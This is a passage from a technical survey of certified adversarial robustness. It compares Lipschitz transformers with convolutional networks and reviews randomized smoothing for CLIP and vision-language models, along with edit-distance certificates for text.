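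Normalization explains the gap only if transformers need it more than convolutional networks do, and the evidence for that is thin. In the LipsFormer experiments, removing normalization lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and CenterNorm, which is Lipschitz, avoided even that loss. LipShiFT uses CenterNorm and still trails convolutional networks. Normalization also cannot account for the 6.0-point gap between the OLSA transformer and the spatial MLP, because neither can use it.

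### Attention as averaging

Attention can be a poor choice for certification even when its bound is exact, because it computes each output as a weighted average, and averaging shrinks differences.

With the attention weights held fixed and collected in a matrix $P$, the layer computes $PX$. Each row of $P$ has non-negative entries that sum to 1. If each token spreads its weight evenly over $k$ tokens, the squared weights in a row sum to $1/k$, and a random difference between two inputs shrinks on average to about $1/\sqrt{k}$ of its length. That is about half for four tokens and an eighth for all 64 tokens of a small image.

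The layer's Lipschitz constant does not measure this loss. If all 64 tokens move by the same vector, their average moves by that vector too, so the constant is exactly 1 and no better proof could lower it. Any other difference between inputs shrinks, which shrinks the margins.

Such a layer preserves all lengths only when $P$ merely reorders the tokens. To preserve lengths, the squares of the entries in each row must add up to 1, as the entries themselves do. Since the entries lie between 0 and 1, one must be 1 and the rest 0. Each token then copies a single token, and no two can copy the same one. A spatial shift is one such reordering, which matches the result for depthwise convolutions that led Hu and colleagues to use shifts in *LipNeXt*.

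Full convolutions and spatial MLPs have more freedom than softmax attention because their weights can be negative. For example, the weights (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) rotate the values at two positions and preserve their norm, but softmax cannot produce the negative weight.

A residual connection can repair the loss, at least for fixed weights. For example, subtracting twice the average from each token is a reflection, which preserves length, and it turns the tokens 3 and 1 into −1 and −3. But the $1 + K$ rule gives a constant of 3 for this layer, so a certificate that uses the rule does not benefit from the repair.

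The attention layer of Furuya and colleagues has this subtractive form, with weights that depend on the input. They read it as a step downhill on a convex function of the token $x$, the logarithm of the weighted sum of $e^{x^\top Ay}$ over the context tokens $y$. With the context held fixed, the Jacobian with respect to $x$ is

$$I - \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(Ay),$$

where Cov is the covariance of the transformed context tokens under the attention weights. In a direction where those tokens have variance $v$, the layer multiplies a change in $x$ by $1 - \eta v$. The upper limit on the step size $\eta$ keeps this factor between −1 and 1.

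This makes the layer a contraction almost everywhere. If no $Ay$ is longer than 10, the largest permitted step $\eta$ is 0.02. A variance of 50 then gives a factor of 0, which erases the difference. A variance of 10 gives 0.8, and twelve such layers would leave 7% of the original length. The factor reaches −1 only if $x$ gives equal weight to opposite tokens at the maximum length. A smaller $\eta$ preserves more of $x$ but gives the context less influence.

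It is less clear whether contraction reduces accuracy much in practice. The padding experiment in *LipNeXt* provides a rough test. With a quarter of the channels shifting on a 16 × 16 grid, zero padding would reduce the norm of a signal spread evenly over the grid by about a fifth in 32 blocks. Hu and colleagues measured a certified accuracy of 72.6% with zero padding and 73.2% with circular padding. The network evidently tolerates a modest loss of norm, perhaps by keeping important features away from the edges, but averaging over four tokens loses more than that in one layer.

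### What Lipschitz transformers can represent

The main theorem of Furuya and colleagues makes it unlikely that Lipschitz transformers trail convolutional networks because they cannot express good robust classifiers. The paper treats a transformer as a function of one query token and a context, the collection of tokens the query attends to. It measures the distance between two contexts by the average distance the tokens must move to turn one into the other (the Wasserstein-1 distance). Its networks alternate the subtractive attention layer with feed-forward layers similar to CPL.

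By the theorem, these networks can approximate any single-output function that is 1-Lipschitz in the query and $C$-Lipschitz in the context, for any positive $C$, provided all tokens lie in a bounded region. For any tolerance, there is a network that satisfies the same two Lipschitz bounds and stays within that tolerance of the function for every query and context. The theorem holds for any number of tokens.

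The proof has two main steps.

1. If two functions belong to the family of networks, so do their maximum and their minimum. This requires running two networks side by side. One attention layer cannot in general do the work of two parallel ones, but two successive layers can.
2. For any two inputs and any two target values, some network in the family takes those values there, provided that they differ by less than the Lipschitz limits allow.

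Together these steps allow the proof to assemble an approximation to any permitted function from simpler pieces.

Requiring 1-Lipschitz scores does not rule out perfect certified accuracy if images of different classes are always at least $2\varepsilon$ apart. For example, the score of each class can be minus the distance to the nearest image of that class, which is 1-Lipschitz. At an image of class $y$, the score of $y$ is 0 and every other score is at most $-2\varepsilon$. A perturbation of size $\delta$ shrinks the gap between two scores by at most $2\delta$, so every image is certified at radius $\varepsilon$. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that perfect robust accuracy is achievable in this sense on many standard datasets.

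The theorem guarantees only existence, though, and does not specify how large the network must be. Robustness is known to require large networks. Hu and colleagues cite a result by Bubeck and Sellke that a smooth decision boundary can take $d$ times as many parameters as a rough one, where $d$ is the number of input values (3,072 for a CIFAR image).

The theorem also doesn't provide a usable certificate. The linear maps at the start and end of the network can have any norm, and the theorem covers only networks whose overall function obeys the limits. The product of the layers' constants could be much larger than those limits. Furuya and colleagues add that the range of each layer's inputs, which limits its step size, is hard to estimate precisely.

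Their way of measuring the context causes a further loss for images. Let the query be a fixed classification token and the context the $n$ patches. A perturbation of l2 length $\delta$ moves the patches by at most $\delta/\sqrt{n}$ on average, so the context limit $C$ gives an l2 constant of $C/\sqrt{n}$, which equals 1 if $C = \sqrt{n}$. But a perturbation confined to one patch moves the average by only $\delta/n$, so the output can then change by at most $\delta/\sqrt{n}$. With 196 patches, this limits the output change to $\delta/14$. A 1-Lipschitz convolutional network has no such restriction.

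Convolutional networks have no other advantage in this theory. The comparable theorem for 1-Lipschitz residual networks also covers only networks with a single output, and Brau and colleagues note that the case of several outputs is unresolved.

### Small datasets and tuning

Attention has no built-in knowledge of neighbouring patches, which may handicap it on small datasets such as CIFAR, but this does not seem to be the main handicap. LipShiFT has this knowledge built in, since it mixes only neighbouring patches, yet without generated images the LiResNet with 5 million parameters beats it by 1.2 points on CIFAR-10, 2.2 on CIFAR-100 and 0.9 on Tiny-ImageNet.

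On CIFAR-10, generated images help LipShiFT less than they help the LiResNet of the same size, which gains 3.2 points. A network short of data should gain more than others from extra images.

ImageNet is another check because it has 1,000 classes and far more images. The smallest transformer in *CertViT* reaches 57.9% ordinary accuracy on it and a reported 21.7% certified accuracy, compared with 45.6% and 35.0% for LiResNet. The transformer has clearly learned to recognize images, so its low certified accuracy comes from either its sensitivity to input changes or a loose bound on that sensitivity.

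The locality explanation still fits part of the evidence. A spatial MLP has to learn which positions are neighbours, and it trails LiResNet by 3.0 points on CIFAR-10 even with exact bounds on its residual connections. More classes also make certified training harder in general. When Hu and colleagues moved from a 100-class subset of ImageNet to the full set, an ordinary LiResNet lost about 10% of its accuracy and a certified one lost about 30%. The OLSA transformer's shortfall grows from 15% of LiResNet's score on CIFAR-10 to 25% on CIFAR-100, as expected if the transformer lacks data or capacity.

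Tuning effort is harder to dismiss as an explanation. In 2023, Hu and colleagues replaced the layers of their 12-block, 512-channel LiResNet with SLL layers, and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 7.4 points, from 66.9% to 59.5%. Lai and colleagues, who designed BRONet, later trained several kinds of layers with generated images and a newer recipe. In their results, which Hu and colleagues reproduce in *LipNeXt*, SLL reaches 76.8%, 1.3 points below the LiResNet approach at 78.1%.

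Most of the gap disappeared. Other convolutional methods made similar gains in certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 between their original papers and this retraining. Most of the networks also grew, so the gains come from size, data and training recipe together.

| Method | Original (%) | Retrained (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 61.4 | 77.7 | 16.3 |
| SOC | 62.6 | 78.2 | 15.6 |
| LOT | 64.3 | 76.4 | 12.1 |
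| SLL | 64.8 | 76.8 | 12.0 |

Each gain is larger than the OLSA transformer's deficit of 9.7 points, which was measured with a recipe developed for convolutions. No published work has made a similar effort for an attention layer. LipShiFT comes closest, using the EMMA loss and generated images from the newer recipe. It improved only slightly, but it comes from a single workshop paper.

### Separating the causes

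Loose residual bounds are the best-supported explanation for the gap, because the conventional residual network differs from LiResNet only in its block. Capacity and tuning clearly matter too, but as much for convolutional networks as for transformers. Little evidence supports missing normalization or limited expressive power as explanations. The part of the gap due to attention itself remains unexplained, because replacing attention with a spatial MLP changes the looseness of the bounds, the averaging and the image-dependent weights all at once.

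Some of this could be settled without training a new model. Measuring the OLSA transformer's ordinary accuracy and its accuracy under a strong attack would show where it loses images. If it classified about 80% of images correctly and resisted attacks on far more than 56.6%, the bound would be too loose. If its ordinary accuracy were already low, a tighter proof would recover little. Finding each attention layer's most sensitive direction, and comparing the response there with the response to typical differences between images, would then help distinguish a loose bound from averaging, because averaging shrinks the typical responses but leaves the largest one close to the bound.

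A training experiment could isolate the properties of attention one at a time. LipNeXt is a good base because its blocks have no residual connections and every part other than the shift has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The experiment would replace only the shift and tune each version with the same budget.

| Mixing layer | Local | Averages | Depends on the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial shift | Yes | No | No |
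| Learned orthogonal matrix across positions | No | No | No |
| Fixed non-negative weights, with rows and columns that add up to 1 | No | Yes | No |
| Attention with a proven constant of 1 | No | Yes | Yes |

The first three layers have exact bounds, so the drops between neighbouring rows would measure the effect of losing locality and then of averaging. A further drop in the last row would come from image-dependent weights and any looseness in their bound. Training the same four networks without Lipschitz constraints would show how much of each drop is unrelated to certification, and repeating the experiment on ImageNet would show how much is due to small datasets. LipNeXt certifies 53.6% on CIFAR-10 even without shifts, so a mixing layer that scored near 54% would be contributing almost nothing.

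## What the results imply for certifying foundation models

A foundation model is a large network that developers pretrain on broad data and others adapt to many tasks. Most are transformers with dot-product attention, and they are far larger than any attention-based transformer with a confirmed deterministic certificate. Whether a Lipschitz bound could work at that scale depends partly on how well a transformer can learn while its weights stay small.

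### Language models with capped weights

Newhouse and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants*, tested this on language models with 2 million and 145 million parameters. Their method limits the weight matrices after every training step, whereas LipsFormer controls them only at the start of training. They keep dot-product attention and make three changes around it.

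1. Each residual connection computes the weighted average $\frac{N-1}{N}x + \frac{1}{N}g(x)$, where $N$ is the number of layers. If the block $g$ has a constant of 1, so does the result.
2. Attention divides its scores by the dimension $d$ instead of $\sqrt{d}$. This gives it a small constant as long as the root mean square (RMS) of every token's entries stays at or below 1.
3. The network has no layer normalization, and it divides GELU by 1.1289, its steepest slope.

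After each training step, the method brings the largest singular value of every weight matrix back under a cap. Spectral normalization does this by rescaling the whole matrix, which shrinks all singular values by the same factor. Two alternatives mainly reduce the large ones. *Duality, Weight Decay, and Metrized Deep Learning* (Newhouse, 2025), a thesis on the same line of work, describes odd polynomials that act directly on singular values. For example, $W - 0.1\,WW^\top W$ turns a singular value of 1 into 0.9, but one of 0.2 into 0.199. The caps work best with Muon, an optimizer whose updates have a fixed spectral norm. Each step can then raise the largest singular value only by a known amount, so the correction needed afterward is small.

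The small model, trained on Shakespeare's text, reached 60% accuracy (the share of next tokens predicted correctly) with a Lipschitz bound below 2. The table shows the 145-million-parameter models, trained on internet text. Its last column gives the largest value inside the network on a test batch.

| Model | Cap on singular values | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy (%) | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
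| Unconstrained baseline | None | None | 39.4 | 148,480 |
| Capped | 1 | 10 | 21.2 | 14 |
| Capped | 8 | $10^{110}$ | 36.5 | 292 |
| LipsFormer design | None | $10^{130}$ | 30.1 | 61 |
| Capped | 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5 | 160 |

The last model matches the baseline, but it was trained on four times as many tokens. Its bound is so large because a cap of 16 lets the possible token size grow at every layer, and the Lipschitz constant of dot-product attention grows with the square of that size. If the size limit grows by a fixed factor per layer, the exponent of the overall bound grows roughly with the square of the depth. The real activations stayed small, so the bound is probably very loose, as Newhouse and colleagues acknowledge.

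With a margin of 10, the usual formula $M/(\sqrt{2}L)$ gives a radius of $7 \times 10^{-264}$ for this model. Float32 arithmetic cannot register changes smaller than about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ to a number near 1, so the certificate covers no perturbation. Certifying the standard image radius of 36/255 at the same margin would require a Lipschitz bound of at most 50.

The model with a bound of 10 would get a radius of 0.71, but this is also too large. The bounds use the largest RMS change at any token position, not the l2 norm. If that applies to the output scores too, two scores out of about 50,000 can change a lot while the RMS barely changes. The factor $\sqrt{2}$ then becomes $\sqrt{2 \times 50{,}000}$, or 316, and the radius falls to 0.003. Swapping one word for an unrelated one moves its embedding by about 1.4 in these units, so certifying that swap would require a margin of over 4,000.

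The thesis, from two months earlier, gives bounds of 600 and $10^{274}$ for the same two accuracies. The larger bound has since fallen by a factor of ten billion but is still useless for certification. A tighter global bound may need a different architecture, as Newhouse and colleagues also suggest.

### Four routes for a large pretrained model

To certify a large model, one can smooth its predictions with random noise, convert its weights, replace it with a bounded architecture, or verify its predictions one at a time. For each method, the table gives the largest model that has received a non-trivial certificate on images.

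| Route | Largest model | Certified result | Work per prediction | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | BEiT-L, 305M parameters, behind a 552M diffusion model | 54.3% of ImageNet at l2 radius 1 | 10,000 passes through both networks | Sampling, and accuracy lost to noise |
| Conversion | ViT-T/16 and DeiT-T, about 6M parameters | 21.7% and 17.3% of ImageNet at 36/255, unconfirmed | One pass | Bounds multiply across branches |
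| Rebuilding | LipNeXt, 2B parameters | 41.2% of ImageNet at 36/255, 22.4% at 1 | One pass | Cannot reuse pretrained weights |
| Bound propagation | Vision transformers with two layers | 56 of 69 difficult CIFAR-10 images at l-infinity radius 1/255 | Up to 300 seconds | Bounds loosen with depth |

Smoothing is the only certification method that has worked on a large pretrained transformer. It is practical for checking a limited number of important predictions offline, but far too slow for a live camera feed. Converting the pretrained model into a Lipschitz-constrained one would avoid the delay, but its weights come from training that never limited their norms. The language-model results make conversion look less promising still, since even networks whose norms were limited from the start of training needed enormous Lipschitz bounds to match the accuracy of unconstrained ones.

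Rebuilding the architecture has scaled further than the other deterministic approaches, though LipNeXt has no attention. Making LipNeXt larger is unlikely to be enough to match smoothing. Each time added width doubled the model's size, certified accuracy at radius 1 rose by at most 2 points. At that rate, closing the remaining 32-point gap would take at least 16 doublings, or 130 trillion parameters.

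More varied training data is a better prospect, because BEiT-L owes much of its accuracy to pretraining, while LipNeXt was trained only on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues leave training on large collections of image–text pairs to future work. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an attempt.

Bound propagation seems the least likely to scale to foundation models, which can have dozens of attention layers and far more tokens than the two-layer CIFAR networks. A verifier could handle a small classifier on top of a frozen model, but the guarantee would cover perturbations to the frozen model's output, not to the image.

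### Certificates on embeddings

CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained so that an image's embedding is close to its caption's. To classify an image, a user writes one caption per class, and the model picks the caption whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image's. The user can change the class list at any time, so a certificate for one fixed list has limited use.

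Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, certify the image embedding itself. They scale each embedding to length 1 and average the embeddings of many noisy copies. Let $c$ be the average cosine between the embeddings of the noisy copies and that of the clean image, and let $S = (1+c)/2$, which lies between 0 and 1. This score plays the role of the vote share in ordinary smoothing, so a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ lowers $\Phi^{-1}(S)$ by at most $\varepsilon/\sigma$. The smoothed embedding of the perturbed image therefore keeps a cosine with the clean embedding of at least

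$$2\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(S) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right) - 1,$$

provided that this number is positive. Averaging vectors of length 1 gives a vector no longer than 1, so rescaling the result can only raise a positive cosine.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and $c = 0.9$, which gives $S = 0.95$. The cosine then stays above 0.5 for every perturbation of size up to 0.49. With 10,000 copies, using Hoeffding's inequality to allow for sampling error, with a failure probability of 0.001, lowers this radius to 0.41.

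The encoders stay frozen. A denoiser with about 10 million parameters cleans each noisy image before it is encoded, and a second small network corrects the embedding. The table shows the percentage of images with a certified cosine above 0.5 at σ = 0.5, with both networks added.

| Encoder | Radius 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Average radius | Average radius without additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
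| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 99.5 | 94.3 | 37.2 | 0.8 | 0.455 | 0.101 |
| SigLIP 2, So400m/14 | 99.7 | 98.1 | 56.4 | 2.3 | 0.514 | 0.134 |
| EVA-CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 90.9 | 74.0 | 22.0 | 0.0 | 0.363 | 0.009 |

These certificates cover large, attention-based encoders, and the additions increase the certified radius several times over. However, Xia and colleagues trained the additions on only 5,000 images from 50 ImageNet classes and tested them on 2,500 other images from the same classes, so the results may not carry over to unfamiliar kinds of images.

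They also attacked the protected encoders directly. Under the stronger of two attacks, at a radius of 2, the embeddings kept a cosine similarity above 0.5 for 98% of images with CLIP and 97% with SigLIP 2. That radius is well beyond any certified radius in the table, so the bounds may be conservative, although a better attack might do more damage.

### From an embedding to a task

A cosine of 0.5 allows the embedding to turn by 60 degrees, which is a lot when several captions have similar scores. Suppose the best caption has a cosine of 0.30 with the image, the runner-up has 0.20, and the two captions have a cosine of 0.8 with each other. The two caption vectors are $\sqrt{2(1-0.8)} = 0.632$ apart, so the image embedding lies $0.1/0.632 = 0.158$ from the plane where they tie. The choice of caption is safe only if the cosine between the clean and perturbed embeddings stays above

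$$\sqrt{1 - 0.158^2} = 0.987.$$

To certify this choice at any radius, $c$ must exceed 0.987. In the table, an image counts at radius 0.75 only if $c$ is at least 0.97, and only 0.8% of images reach that with CLIP. So nearly every image can have a certified embedding at a small radius while few have a certified choice between two such captions. The required cosine falls as the gap between the captions' scores grows, dropping to 0.88 for a lead of 0.3 instead of 0.1.

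When the captions are known, ordinary smoothing, which takes a vote over the best caption for each noisy copy, is usually better. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (2023) reduces the computation needed to certify new captions by treating the new classifier as a slightly changed version of one that already has a certificate. If the old classifier assigns a class to at least 90% of noisy copies and the two classifiers disagree on at most 2%, the new one assigns that class to at least 88%. At σ = 0.5, the certified radius falls only from 0.64 to 0.59.

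A rebuilt image encoder with a Lipschitz constant of 1 would need no sampling. If $z$ is its output before rescaling, and $t_y$ and $t_k$ are the embeddings of the winning caption and a rival, the choice is safe against that rival up to a radius of

$$\frac{z \cdot (t_y - t_k)}{\|t_y - t_k\|}.$$

In the example above, an output of length 2 would give a radius of 0.32, more than twice 36/255. The text encoder could be an ordinary transformer, because the captions do not change when someone alters the image. The image encoder would still have to learn from image–text pairs well enough to be useful, and LipNeXt has not yet been tested on this.

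Models that answer questions about images are harder to certify. They pass the image features to a language model, which has no useful Lipschitz bound, so even a feature change certified to be small could produce a different answer. The one-Lipschitz classifier on top of BERT has the same problem, except that there the unbounded network comes before the certified part instead of after it.

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* avoids the problem by sorting complete answers into a few categories, such as harmful and harmless, or the commands a robot can carry out. The noisy copies vote on the category. The guarantee covers the category, not the wording, and relies on a limit on how often the sorting is wrong. The paper also argues that smoothing can use two to three orders of magnitude fewer samples with little loss. This is plausible because the radius grows slowly with sample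 size. Going from 100 copies to 10,000 only about doubles the largest radius smoothing can certify.

Many defences for these models still lack certificates. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) describes two methods that fine-tune CLIP's image encoder on attacked images, neither of which gives a certified radius. TeCoA makes the encoder much more robust but works poorly on classification tasks outside its fine-tuning data. FARE is designed to preserve the original embeddings, so that a larger model built on the encoder still works.

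### Counting edits in text

Text consists of discrete symbols, so a small Euclidean change to a sentence has no direct meaning. A ball around a word's embedding may contain no other word's embedding. Certificates for text can instead count edits, for example with the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into another. This distance is 3 for "kitten" and "sitting".

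Brau and colleagues cite 2025 work on certification under edit distance. The principle is the same as for images. If one edit can lower the margin by at most 2, a prediction with a margin of 5 is safe against any two edits. The certified radius is a whole number of edits.

For very small radii, a program can check every edit. A string of 100 characters from an alphabet of 27 has about 5,300 neighbours at edit distance 1 but around 14 million at distance 2, so larger radii need a bound. The synonym lists that Xu, Shi and colleagues used cover fewer kinds of edit, since they allow word replacements but no insertions or deletions.

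Edit distance can also be a poor measure of how much two sentences differ in meaning. "I do not like it" and "I do now like it" differ by one character and have opposite meanings. If a sentiment classifier is certified at edit distance 1 on the first sentence, it must give the second the same label, so it gets at least one of them wrong.

### The limits of a norm-ball guarantee

An image certificate covers only changes within a given distance, and many harmless changes are larger than the radii used in this field. Brightening every value of a 224 × 224 image by one step out of 255 has an l2 length of 1.52, so a certificate at radius 1 does not cover it. Slightly shifting or rotating an image, or changing the lighting, usually moves it much further. A model can therefore have a certificate for an image and still fail on a photograph of the same scene taken a moment later.

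The guarantee also assumes that someone has altered an original image. This fits a photograph that an attacker tampers with before a system reads it, but it fits less well when the user is the attacker. Xia and colleagues review attacks in which people craft images that make a multimodal model ignore its safety training. They can submit any image, and a certificate around a harmless image does not restrict that choice.

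A certified prediction can also be wrong. Brau and colleagues point out that certifying correctness would require access to the true answer at prediction time, and that no current method comes close. The largest LipNeXt misclassifies 43% of ImageNet images, and the certificate formula applies to those predictions too. If a quarter of them had a certified radius of 36/255, about one in five certified predictions would be wrong. Certified accuracy excludes these cases, but a user with a new image sees only the predicted class and the radius, and cannot tell whether the prediction is wrong.
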